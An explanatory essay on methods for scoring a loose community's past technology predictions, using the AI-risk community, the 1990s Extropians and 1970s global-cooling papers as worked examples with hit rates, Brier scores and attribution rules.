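# How to score a community's past technology predictions

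## The argument from a community's record

A community record is the set of past predictions that people credit to a group with no formal membership or joint forecasts, such as a mailing list, a circle of bloggers or a social movement. People cite these predictions to argue that the group does or doesn't deserve trust on a new question, although nobody keeps an official list of them or has the job of grading them. Such arguments are common in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), because small groups were discussing machines smarter than people long before any company was close to building one.

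In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) judges one community's record good and another's bad. The first is the people who by 2015 already took "transformative AI" seriously, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society. He concludes that events have proved them right and says he now trusts them "much, much more". The second is the Extropians, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s. He cites them as a case of speculation about the future "going badly wrong" and points to Maxwell Tabarrok's review of their predictions. The two communities overlap. Tabarrok's post introducing that review, *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the group's prominent members, and Bostrom also sat on the main panel at the 2015 conference that changed Matthews's view of people worried about AI. Bostrom's forecasts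 could count toward either record, depending on how the scorer defines each community.

### Matthews's evidence and a reply

Matthews was a journalist at Vox in 2015 and now works for the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. His essay, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on April 15, 2026, retracts his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). In the summer of 2015 he attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. He knew the movement mostly for malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals, but most conversations at the conference were about AI. His article complained that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research. He now explains that he doubted the danger from AI partly because so few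 others were raising it. He assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock.

Some of his evidence that he was wrong comes from people's later careers. At the conference he met Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and did much to establish the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He also met Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. All three correctly bet their careers on AI becoming very important.

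At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the same community, made predictions about AI in 2025. Matthews calls these very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report that anticipated very fast growth in AI, projected $520 billion of infrastructure investment for 2026. When Matthews wrote, the industry was on track for $650–700 billion.

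He hedges all this more than his title suggests. He calls trusting a whole community "a blunt heuristic", and the members of this one disagree a great deal. In 2015, Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time. The people he met were all open to the possibility that AI would matter enormously, but they did not share an estimate of how dangerous it was. His trust in them is also limited now. He would have dismissed a forecast of 30% economic growth a year outright in 2015, whereas today he views it with "extreme skepticism" and listens to the case for it.

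In a reply titled *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj grants that the community was right but asks whether that did any good. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, whom henryaj counts as early effective altruists, helped invent the training method that turned raw language models into useful assistants. Other members of the movement worked out early that larger models would improve predictably, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. People who feared the technology may therefore have sped up its development. Henryaj admits that nobody knows whether others would have done the same work anyway.

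The objection affects what a reader may infer from the forecasts, not how accurate they were. If the forecasters helped to build what they forecast, their success is partly evidence of skill at building. The objection also separates trust in a group's predictions from trust in its advice about what to do, which Matthews's essay tends to conflate. The people he met were right that AI would be important, and he also credits them with seeing that preparing for it was among the best uses of a career.

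### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from a good record needs five premises.

1. The community made the predictions, and not only some of its members.
2. The predictions cited are representative of the ones the community made.
3. They came true as stated.
4. Rival forecasters did worse on the same matters.
5. The past predictions resemble the question now at stake.

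These premises imply that the community's present forecasts deserve extra weight. A premise that is only partly true still supports some extra weight, but less.

Matthews's essay meets some of the five premises better than others. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to his Vox article in 2015 with *Effective altruism is a big tent*, which described the effective altruists focused on AI as "in the minority". A claim that effective altruism as a whole foresaw the rise of AI would therefore fail the first premise. Matthews avoids this by counting only the people who were predicting transformative AI more than a decade ago. That makes the premise true, but almost by definition, because a group selected for one successful prediction is certain to have that prediction in its record. When he turns to Cotra and Wildeford, he widens the group to anyone who "came out of the broad EA/AI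 risk milieu", so the 2025 forecasts come from a different group from the one credited with the 2015 success.

He offers little support for the second premise. He names three forecasters from a community that contains many more. He says he trusts Cotra's and Wildeford's judgment on AI in general, which is a better way to choose them than searching for whoever scored well, but a reader cannot tell how including the other forecasters would change the average.

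Whether the third prediction was right depends on how one reads it. Investment of $650–700 billion exceeds Aschenbrenner's figure of $520 billion by 25 to 35%. The forecast was right if it meant that spending would reach at least $520 billion, but it was much too low as a point estimate. His critics, who thought him far too bullish, would least have expected an error in that direction.

Matthews compares the community with his own younger self and with the institutions that were not preparing in 2015. There is some firmer evidence that other informed people expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which AI models' scores on standard tests had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. But this evidence covers only a short, recent period,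 and a panel assembled to forecast AI is a poor substitute for the banks and computer science departments of 2015.

The fifth premise matters most in practice because people now accept that AI is important. They still disagree about whether it will bring 30% growth, sudden mass unemployment or a catastrophe. Someone who was right in 2015 about AI's importance could be wrong about each of these.

A critic who argues from a community's failures needs the counterpart of each premise an admirer needs. The critic must show that the community as a whole made the failed predictions, that the failures are typical of its record, that the predictions failed as stated, that rivals did better, and that the old questions resemble the new one. Critics skip steps as readily as admirers do. The comparison with rivals is easy to forget. If everybody misjudged the 1990s equally badly, the Extropians' errors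 are a reason to distrust long-range forecasting in general, but not to rank the Extropians below other groups. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, an essay against deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, is unusually candid about whether the failures are typical. It lists his mistakes under a heading that describes them as "cherry-picked".

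### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest measure forecasting researchers use to score a set of predictions is the hit rate, which is the number of hits divided by the number of predictions graded. A hit is a prediction that the grader, a person or panel, counts as having come true. The hit rate is easy to understand, but a forecaster can inflate it to close to 100% by predicting only safe things.

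Measuring calibration requires predictions stated as probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. This rewards honesty about uncertainty, but *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses the example of rain to show that calibration alone is not enough. If it rains in a town on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who announces 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half, with rain following at those rates, is also calibrated, and these forecasts do help people decide. Statisticians call this extra quality sharpness.

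The Brier score takes account of both. For each question, let p be the probability that the forecaster gave and let o be the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of the squared gaps:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the rain example, the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.16.

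A real case comes from a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran on what would happen in 2025. Among other things it asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median probability for each question. Three of them resolved, all "yes":

| Would OpenAI raise the risk level for... | p | o | (p − o)² |
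|---|---|---|---|
| cybersecurity | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 |
| model autonomy | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| Mean | | | 0.2575 |

If any probability above 50% counts as a "yes", the median forecaster got two of the three questions right, a respectable hit rate. However, the Brier score of 0.2575 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. The two measures disagree because the forecaster was fairly confident on the question they got wrong but cautious on the others. Checking calibration cannot resolve this disagreement, since three questions are far too few to compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

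The survey also asked a fourth question, about persuasion, with a median answer of 40%. OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year, and the question went unresolved. A "no" would have lowered the average score to about 0.233, better than a constant 50% forecast, while a "yes" would have raised it to about 0.283.

Brier scores also mislead when compared across different sets of questions. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against such comparisons, and against reading a low score as proof of good calibration. A forecaster who always gives a 5% chance to events that happen 1% of the time overstates the risk fivefold. Yet their expected score is 0.0115, much better than the 0.16 of our skillful weather forecaster, because rare events are easy to score well on. We therefore learn little about a forecaster from a Brier score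 alone until someone else has answered the same questions.

### From tournaments to scattered prose

In a forecasting tournament, the organizer writes the questions and the rules for settling them in advance, and the entrants answer before anyone knows the outcome. Because the set of questions is fixed, forecasters can't leave their bad answers out of the score. A tournament also shows how each forecaster did relative to the others, which a description such as "very, very accurate" does not. For example, Epoch AI reports that Cotra came 3rd and Wildeford 14th out of 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey.

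Even *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) is an imperfect record of a community's predictions, because respondents could skip any question and the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered in January after the announcement had a much better guide to the year-end result of 40.7% than someone who answered in early December.

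The ranks also bear on a narrower question than the one Matthews asked. Three-quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. Most respondents belonged to the community or were close to it, so a high rank shows that Cotra and Wildeford predicted better than others who broadly shared their outlook. It doesn't show how people with that outlook did compared with skeptics.

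The survey offers only weak evidence on that point, and it counts against the fifth premise. Over one year, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast test scores about as well as those who expected them later, and the small difference favored the later group.

Most of a community's record consists of essays, forum posts, interviews and conference remarks rather than tournament forecasts, and the formula can hardly be applied to it. For example, Matthews attributes to the people he met in 2015 the view that AI "could prove hugely important". This gives no probability p. Someone who privately put the chance at 10% could have said it, and so could someone at 90%. If the grader decides that the event has happened, the first person's squared error is 0.81 and the second's is 0.01, close to the two ends of the scale. There is no agreed outcome o either, because nobody wrote down in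 2015 what "hugely important" would look like. The prediction also has no deadline, so a grader could count it as a hit in any year but has no date at which to score it a miss.

Career choices tell a grader very little about how likely people thought an upheaval was, although Matthews relies on them. A person who gives up another profession for AI safety plainly thinks the probability is high enough to act on, but that probability may be quite low. If the stakes are the future of humanity, a 5% chance could justify the choice as well as an 80% chance could, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. The choice does show that the person took the possibility seriously, which Matthews says he failed to do.

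The rivals are even harder to score, because an institution that never published a forecast about AI has no Brier score to compare with anyone's. Matthews's essay mostly presents the banks and insurers of 2015 as having done nothing. He is unsure why, and suggests that they may have been bad at prediction or less interested in trying.

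## Whose predictions count: membership and the 1990s Extropians

Unlike a company, a mailing list has nobody with the authority to speak for it. Anyone who scores its record therefore needs an attribution rule, which determines when one person's prediction counts as the community's. People who praise or mock a community's record seldom state the rule they used.

In practice, scorers mostly use four rules. Under the any-member rule, the community gets credit or blame for a prediction if at least one member made it. Under the majority rule, most members must have believed it. Under the leaders rule, only the predictions of the best-known figures count. Under the publications rule, the only predictions that count are those in the group's own publications, such as a magazine, a manifesto or a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ).

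Each rule rewards something besides foresight. The any-member rule favors large and talkative groups, because every extra post is another chance of a hit, though a hostile scorer can search the same posts for misses. The majority rule favors groups whose members think alike, and one person's early insight doesn't count until most of the others agree. The leaders rule favors groups with members who later became famous, sometimes because one of their predictions came true. The publications rule favors groups with cautious editors, since a group that publishes nothing has no misses.

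### When a group believes something

Philosophers have long debated a version of this problem, namely what makes it true that a group believes something. On a summative account, a group believes a claim when all or most of its members believe it. Anthony Quinton defended this view in *Social Objects* (1975), arguing that talk about a group's beliefs is indirect talk about its members' beliefs. The majority rule applies the summative account to predictions.

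Margaret Gilbert's best-known objection, in *On Social Facts* (1989), concerns a college whose Food Committee and Library Committee have the same members. All of them privately think the college meals contain too much starch. If they have settled this as the Food Committee, it seems right to say that the Food Committee believes it and the Library Committee has no opinion. So every member of a group can believe something without it being the group's belief. Gilbert also argued for the converse. A poetry discussion group may settle on a reading that none of its members personally accepts, and they will still defend it as the group's reading.

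On her own account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Each member has openly shown that they are ready to take part, everyone knows this, and nobody can cancel the commitment alone. If a member publicly contradicts the view without first saying "personally", the others have grounds for complaint. Almost no forecast from a loose community will pass this test. The publications rule comes closest to it, but only where the group agreed to the publication, since printing an author's article in a magazine doesn't commit the readers to anything.

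Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that even knowing everything each member thinks may not settle what the group thinks. Suppose three people in 1995 consider whether molecular assemblers (machines that build things atom by atom) will exist by 2015, and whether assemblers would be enough to end aging.

| | Assemblers by 2015 | Assemblers would end aging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
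| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A scorer who polls the two claims separately will conclude that the group predicted both, while one who asks about the combination will conclude that the group rejected it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. If the claims include two propositions and their combination, no method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments while accepting any consistent set of opinions from the members, treating all members alike and treating all claims alike. A committee gets around this by adopting a procedure, such as voting on the separate claims and accepting whatever follows from them. A mailing list never adopts one, so whoever scores it decades later has to choose.

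### The arithmetic of the any-member rule

Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, remarks that someone who makes enough predictions is "bound to eventually get one right" by chance. He has a single forecaster in mind, but the same thing happens faster in a group. Suppose that a community has 200 members, and that each has a 2% chance of having said something that fits a later event. If they speak independently, the chance that at least one of them said it is

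1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

If each of a community's 200 members has a 2% chance of having made a prediction that fits what happened, four of them will have made one on average. An admirer who finds four prescient old posts has therefore found about as many as we would expect by chance. Even with only 35 members, it is more likely than not that at least one made such a prediction. If each of the 200 also has a 2% chance of having predicted the opposite, the probability that the community made both predictions is over 96%.

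The independence assumption matters a good deal. Members of a community read the same books and repeat each other's ideas, and if all 200 echoed one person, the chance would stay at 2%. Real groups fall between that extreme and full independence. But 200 is small for a community with a magazine. With 3,000 readers, a one-in-a-thousand chance for each gives a 95% chance of at least one match.

The any-member rule has one proper use, which is to refute a claim that nobody predicted something. One clear example is enough for that, but it doesn't show that the community predicted it. A scorer would do better to credit the person who wrote the prediction.

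### Who the Extropians were

The Extropians took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. More offered "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality and growth, the opposite of the decay people associate with entropy. The magazine had reached 17 issues by 1996, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index of its contents. Its founders also set up an Extropy Institute, which held its first conference in 1994, according to the institute's *Support our future*. A busy email list grew around the magazine and the institute. Members' favorite subjects were life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology, AI and "uploading" (transferring a mind to a computer). *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, introduced them as a "boundlessly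 optimistic Californian cult".

Membership in the Extropians is hard to define. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another one and took part only online, apart from small groups that met in California, Washington and Boston. *The Extropian Creed* reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers. Counting subscribers, people who posted on the mailing list, conference speakers or self-described extropians would each produce a different membership roll.

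The group's own attempt to define membership doesn't help a scorer much. In Hibbert, Eder and colleagues' *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Eric Watt Forste lists qualities he thought went with calling oneself an extropian, including curiosity, optimism, not treating authorities as the final word, and disagreeing with another extropian on at least one point. He was partly joking, but people who describe themselves this way have hardly made a joint commitment to a forecast. They came close to a joint commitment on values, with the official principles of Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Dynamic Optimism comes closest to a prediction, but it has no date.

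Lists of prominent members differ as well. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Extropian Creed* adds Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* to the names "behind the movement". Minsky helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a research field, 32 years before the Extropians' magazine existed. If he counts as a member with no time limit, everything he ever predicted counts toward the Extropians' score.

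Yudkowsky is a harder case. In November 1996 he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. The message, *Nanotechnology*, describes the Extropians as a group "to whose mailing list I am subscribed". He mentions "our happy group", but also complains that actually doing something is a concept foreign to "these people". A scorer could cite the message to count him as a member or to exclude him. The choice matters because Yudkowsky made bold technology forecasts in those years and later disowned them.

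### Seven estimates from 1995

In 2023 Maxwell Tabarrok graded a set of forecasts from 1995, and Matthews cites this review when he says the Extropians' speculation went badly wrong. Tabarrok describes the forecasts as the best estimates by Drexler, Nick Szabo and five others of when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that mine asteroids and copy themselves. Neither has arrived, so estimates of 2025 or earlier were wrong, while later ones could still prove right.

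The seven are almost certainly the contributors to "Future Forecasts", a feature in issue 15 of the magazine. Reboil lists them as Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, More and Szabo. Benford is a physicist and science fiction novelist. Bridge ran the cryonics organization Alcor, and Miller and Szabo were computer scientists. FM-2030 (1930–2000) was a futurist who had changed his name to mark the hundredth birthday he expected to celebrate.

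These are good forecasts to grade because the same people answered the same questions at the same time, in print. They are harder to treat as the community's forecasts, mainly because of how the seven people were chosen and less because there were only seven. The magazine asked well-known people, several of whom had built careers on the technologies in question. If it had instead drawn seven members at random and all seven had expected an early end to aging, that would be strong evidence about the rest, because an evenly split membership would produce such a result only once in 128 draws. At least one of those asked, FM-2030, was more of an honored elder than a member. The same issue profiled him as a "pioneering futurist", and the magazine had been reviewing his work since issue 4.

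There is also reason to expect well-known people to have more extreme views than the membership. Hanson (1998), in *The Problem with Futurism*, discusses More's complaint about a newspaper article on life extension. More had told the reporter that he wouldn't say when a major breakthrough would come, because it depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict. The article still contrasted careful scientists with futurists, who "rarely worry about exactly how or when" their predictions will come true. Hanson thought the reporter had seen the stereotype so clearly that she didn't notice More was an exception.

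Hanson then described the incentives behind the stereotype. People who crave coverage say extreme things because the press rewards them. Academics show their competence by saying only what they can support with specific evidence, which biases their estimates toward a future much like the present. Other people notice this bias and try to balance it with still more extreme estimates. If Hanson is right, a scorer who relies on old press clippings to find out what a community's leaders believed will think the community was more extreme than it was. Such a scorer would record More as making reckless promises about aging, when he had just declined to make one.

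Hanson returned to the subject in December 1999, observing that skeptics of futurism like to look at how far off past predictions were, but that the people newspapers and magazines choose to write about the future are mostly not decent futurists. In a reply to Hanson's *Futurism not so hard after all?*, Damien Broderick (1999) posted an article he had just written for a national newspaper in Australia and asked whether it was the kind of thing Hanson abhorred. He predicted artificial intelligence by around 2025, self-copying assemblers by 2050 or earlier, and perhaps an end to routine aging by 2050. Broderick told the list that he had left out the Singularity, an expected point when technology advances too fast for anyone to foresee what follows, because it would put off ordinary readers. His published forecast was therefore milder than what he would say among friends. This is the opposite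 of the distortion Hanson described, and a scorer has no general way to correct for both.

### What the members expected

A grader who wants to apply the majority rule needs to know what ordinary members thought, and the closest thing to a poll is a sentence in the FAQ. Hibbert and colleagues give about 2035 as the "most common guess" for the near edge of the Singularity. This need not be the majority's guess, since 2035 would still be the most common if 15% of members named it and the rest spread their guesses across the century. The FAQ also supports the date with a calculation, which assumes that a human brain has about 50,000 times the raw power of the computers an engineer's salary could buy in 1998, and that the power available for a given price doubles every two years. At that rate, power would grow about 64,000-fold in 32 years, which gives a date of 2030, five years earlier than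 the guess.

Robert Munafo, who hosts a selection from the FAQ on his website and edited some of it, gives another figure elsewhere on the site. His *Extropianism* says that Extropians in the late 1990s expected the date to be around 2027, which he calls an average of several predictions. One of these came from fitting a curve to world population growth. The FAQ's figure is the most common opinion among people, while Munafo's is an average across methods, and the two differ by eight years. Munafo adds that by 2014 the expected date had moved to about 2045, so it was still roughly 30 years away. Someone grading the community in 2028 could mark the prediction as failed, not yet due or withdrawn, depending on which of these statements they had found.

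Each answer in the FAQ carries the initials of the people who wrote it, so the FAQ isn't a collective statement either. In the answer on nanotechnology, David Krieger wrote that computers millions of times denser, cell-repairing robots and desktop factories could arrive "in as little as ten years" if there were no world wars or economic upheavals. In the same sentence he gave his personal guess as 20 or 25 years. He was writing in the 1990s, so even the slower estimate had run out by about 2025 without any such factories. Both estimates were wrong, but quoting only the ten years makes his error look much larger. A scorer who uses the hosted version also needs to separate the original text from Munafo's later changes. The passage on the Singularity treats the computers of 1998 as current, but a few lines further on it describes processor speeds leveling off at about 5 GHz, which happened years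 later.

Predictions by individual members and their neighbors were spread much more widely. *future history*, a web page of dated predictions from many sources, includes several from a sister list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. In April 1996 Dan Clemmensen thought the Singularity might come within ten years. He later proposed a reunion on the Moon for May 1, 2006, assuming that everyone came through the Singularity with their minds intact. In 1997 Joseph Strout expected a mouse to be uploaded in 2050 and a human being in 2100. Chris Peterson of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, projected that the technology would arrive around 2015. The page also includes Anders Sandberg's announcement that the Singularity would happen on December 21, 2012, citing the Maya, the writer Terence McKenna and a role-playing game. Sandberg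 put a smiley after it, but the any-member rule still counts the prediction because it makes no exception for jokes.

Outsiders readily asked the Extropians for a single answer. In June 1999 an editor at *Wired* opened a message with "Greetings, Extropians" and asked when the world would get life extension, personal flying machines and other long-promised technologies. Michael Lorrey (1999), replying in *Question from Wired magazine*, introduced himself as a libertarian-leaning extropian from New Hampshire and offered "my opinions and recommendations". He was careful to present these views as his own, a qualification that a journalist or later grader could easily have dropped.

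### The members try to check their own record

Some people on the list wanted to review its past predictions. Early in 2001, Randy Smith wrote that there always seemed to be a lot of predictions about when some marvelous technology would be available, and that he would like to see all the failed ones. He had tried to find them himself, but the archive's search tool was inadequate and the work took too long, so he asked for volunteers.

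Greg Burch, a lawyer and vice president of the Extropy Institute, answered in March with his own forecasts. In *Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?* (2001), he recalls that three years earlier he had compiled predictions for 2000 to 2015, with comments from the list. He now judged that he had been most wrong about space technology, where he was "characteristically over-optimistic", and a little too conservative about computers. He called his medical and biotechnology predictions "spot-on".

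Burch was candid to report a failure at all, and few pundits would have gone back to look. But his exercise is weak evidence. He graded himself, and he did so less than 15 months into a 16-year period, when most of the forecasts could not yet have proved right or wrong. "Spot-on" can only have meant that events seemed to be heading the right way. Smith had asked about the list as a whole, but he got the record of one officer who was willing to be checked. Smith's own proposal was biased too, since a search for failed predictions leaves out the successful ones.

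The archive did become easier to search when a commenter on Luke's timeline of early ideas about AI risk put up a public copy. The commenter had noticed that the site holding the messages from 1998 to 2003 blocked search engines. The copy also included messages from 1996 and 1997, which Luke had understood to be private. If he was right, some posts in the community's "public record" came from people who thought they were talking only to one another. Such posts may be a more honest guide to what someone believed than an article, but they are poor evidence of what the community told the public.

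The list's members could have left a much better record of their predictions. In 1992 Hanson proposed in *Extropy* a market called "Idea Futures", where people would bet on scientific and technical questions. The Los Angeles Daily News (1995) quoted him as saying that the purpose was to reward good predictors fairly and discourage "lousy" ones. Prices in such a market can serve as probabilities, so a grader could have applied the Brier score to them directly. The prices would also have weighted members by how much they were willing to stake, in effect a fifth attribution rule. Hanson wanted to use real money, but in 1998 he noted that this was still illegal.

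### Bitcoin, AI and the difference between predicting and building

A writer for the newsletter Roots of Progress remarked that the Extropians seemed to have "sort of disbanded without directly accomplishing much". Max More replied that people in the community "created Bitcoin, developed AI and neural nets, and many other things". He conceded that they didn't use the term "extropian" but said "that's where they came from".

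Someone who builds an electronic currency has shown skill, and presumably thought it had some chance of working, but hasn't made a forecast, because they haven't told anybody what will happen or when. The Neural Archive's entry for *Extropy n.2* dates Hal Finney's article "Protecting privacy with electronic cash" to 1993, some 15 years before Bitcoin. Two years later, issue 15 of the magazine carried three articles on digital or private money alongside the seven forecasts. The editors had noticed a subject that became important, but this would count as a prediction only if a contributor had written that such money would come into wide use, preferably with a date.

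More's examples also depend on who counts as a member. He states that Finney "and several other extropians" created Bitcoin. Finney belonged to the community and was among the first people to run the Bitcoin software, but its inventor used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, whose identity is still disputed. Tabarrok is more careful and says that the three likely candidates, Finney, Szabo and Wei Dai, were all Extropians. Even if one of them was Nakamoto, that would be evidence about one inventor, or a few, rather than about the community.

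The claim about neural networks is much weaker. Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for developing the modern kind, don't appear among the authors in Reboil's index. The index does list a long-running series by Simon Levy, beginning in issue 4, that explained neural networks to the magazine's readers. The Extropians deserve credit for paying attention to the technology, but other people developed it.

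People can "come from" a community in many ways. More says the novelist Charles Stross got the ideas for *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. If reading is enough, nobody can say how many people the community contained, and a scorer will tend to remember the readers who succeeded rather than the thousands of others who read the same messages and did nothing that anyone has recorded. A simple safeguard is to count only people who were members at the date of the prediction. This excludes people whom admirers claim as members after a success, or whom critics claim as members after an embarrassment. Finney counts for electronic cash because he was writing for the magazine in 1993, but Minsky doesn't count for the founding of AI.

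More's claim is easier to defend if it is that the list attracted an unusual number of people who later mattered. Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Szabo and Finney took part in the 1990s, before most of them were well known. That is evidence that the community was good at spotting talent and ideas, much like the evidence Matthews draws from the careers of the people he met in 2015. It doesn't tell us whether to believe such people when they agree on a date, and they often disagree. Mindplex's report on a recent reunion, *An extropian festival*, describes Yudkowsky warning that advanced AI threatens human existence, while other participants stress the existential risk of not building it.

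### Four verdicts on one community

The evidence above gives a different result under each rule.

| Rule | What enters the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | Broderick's AI by around 2025, Krieger's nanotechnology in 10 to 25 years, and thousands of other posts | Right and wrong about almost everything |
| Majority | A Singularity in about 2035, if the commonest guess stands in for the majority's | Not yet due |
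| Leaders | The seven estimates of 1995, and Burch's forecasts for 2000–2015 | Poor on aging and space, better on computers |
| Publications | The seven estimates again, the FAQ's dates, and articles on electronic cash and neural networks | Good choice of subjects, poor dates |

More and Matthews disagree about hardly any facts concerning the Extropians, and each could accept everything the other has said about the 1990s without changing his verdict. Their verdicts differ because they count different things. Matthews relies on the estimates of seven prominent people, which count under both the leaders rule and the publications rule. More relies on the achievements of whichever participants did best, which is the any-member rule with inventions counted as well as predictions.

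Which rule to use depends on what the record is for. Someone deciding how much to trust a famous member's new forecast should look at the past forecasts of famous members, preferably those of the same person. Someone reading a survey of a whole community should look for earlier surveys. It is a mistake to switch rules halfway, for instance by using one member's good guess from 1996 to support what most of the community believes today. A scorer who can't decide between the rules can report the result under each of them, as in the table. A verdict that holds under all four is much stronger than one that depends on a single rule. For the Extropians, the claim that comes closest to this is that they expected nanotechnology too soon, and even that is only a guess about the majority, since nobody polled them.

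### Counting papers on global cooling

A dispute about climate science provides an example of more disciplined attribution. People who doubt forecasts of global warming often say that climate scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling, even a new ice age. If they had, it would be a large miss for the entire profession. The doubters usually cite a handful of press articles, especially *Newsweek*'s "The Cooling World" from 1975, and a few scientific papers.

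In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), climate scientists Thomas Peterson and William Connolley and newspaper reporter John Fleck tested the claim that scientists in the 1970s had reached a consensus on global cooling. They used peer-reviewed papers from 1965 to 1979 to represent the profession's views. They searched journal archives for terms such as "global cooling" and "global warming", then followed the references in the papers they found. They kept the papers that dealt with climate change over decades to a century, and classified each as cooling, warming or neutral, according to whether it predicted, implied or gave supporting evidence for either trend. They also counted how often other scientists cited each paper up to 1983.

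| | Papers | Share of papers | Citations | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 10% | 325 | 12% |
| Neutral | 20 | 28% | 424 | 15% |
| Warming | 44 | 62% | 2,043 | 73% |

Among the papers that took a side, 44 favored warming and seven favored cooling. Climate scientists therefore predicted both under the any-member rule, and warming under the majority rule. The leaders rule would give more weight to influential work, which citations roughly measure. Weighting the papers by citations gives the same ratio of about six to one, because the warming and cooling papers both averaged 46 citations. This suggests that scientists had not ignored the case for cooling, though few had made it.

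Some of the seven also predicted less than the legend suggests. S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated in 1971 that a fourfold increase in fine particles in the air could cool the surface by as much as 3.5°C, perhaps enough to start an ice age if the cooling lasted several years. This conditional claim fails as a forecast only if the particles increase by that much and the cooling doesn't follow.

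One weakness of the survey is that it counts papers rather than people, so a scientist who wrote five papers counts five times as much as one who wrote one, and scientists who had no opinion may have written none. Deciding what a paper "implies" also takes judgment, and the three authors made those judgments themselves. But they published the list of papers with their classifications, so a critic who thinks they missed or misclassified a paper can name it, and everyone can see how much it changes the total. To overturn the majority among the papers that took a side, the critic would need to find at least 38 more that point to cooling.

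A similar count of the Extropians is possible for the years the list's archive covers. The scorer would pick a technology, collect every message that gave a date for it, and count each author once. People who declined to give a date, as More did, would need to be counted separately, as the neutral papers were. The count would still leave out subscribers who never posted, who may well have been less sure about the future than those who did.

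## Which statements are counted: selection and cherry-picking

After deciding whose predictions count, a scorer has to decide which of those people's statements to grade. The sampling frame is the list or archive that the graded predictions come from. "The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus" counted papers from the journal literature of 1965 to 1979. An essayist who defends a community by recalling a few prescient old posts is using a poor sampling frame, their own memory.

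Cherry-picking means choosing which predictions to report based on how they turned out. People often do it in good faith, though the word suggests dishonesty. A prediction that came true makes a good story, while people rarely have a reason to mention one that didn't.

### How selection changes a hit rate

Suppose a community made 1,000 predictions and 20% of them came true. If people remember half of the 200 hits but only a tenth of the 800 misses, they will remember 100 hits and 80 misses, and the community will seem to have been right 56% of the time.

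In general, let h be the true hit rate, and let k be how many times as likely people are to remember a hit as a miss. Then

remembered hit rate = kh / (kh + 1 − h)

In this example, the true odds of a hit are 1 to 4. Being five times as likely to remember a hit as a miss multiplies those odds by five, to 5 to 4. Critics who are five times as likely to remember a miss have the opposite bias, which reduces the odds to 1 to 20, or a hit rate of about 5%.

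| True hit rate | As admirers remember it (k = 5) | As critics remember it (k = 1/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 20% | 56% | 5% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |

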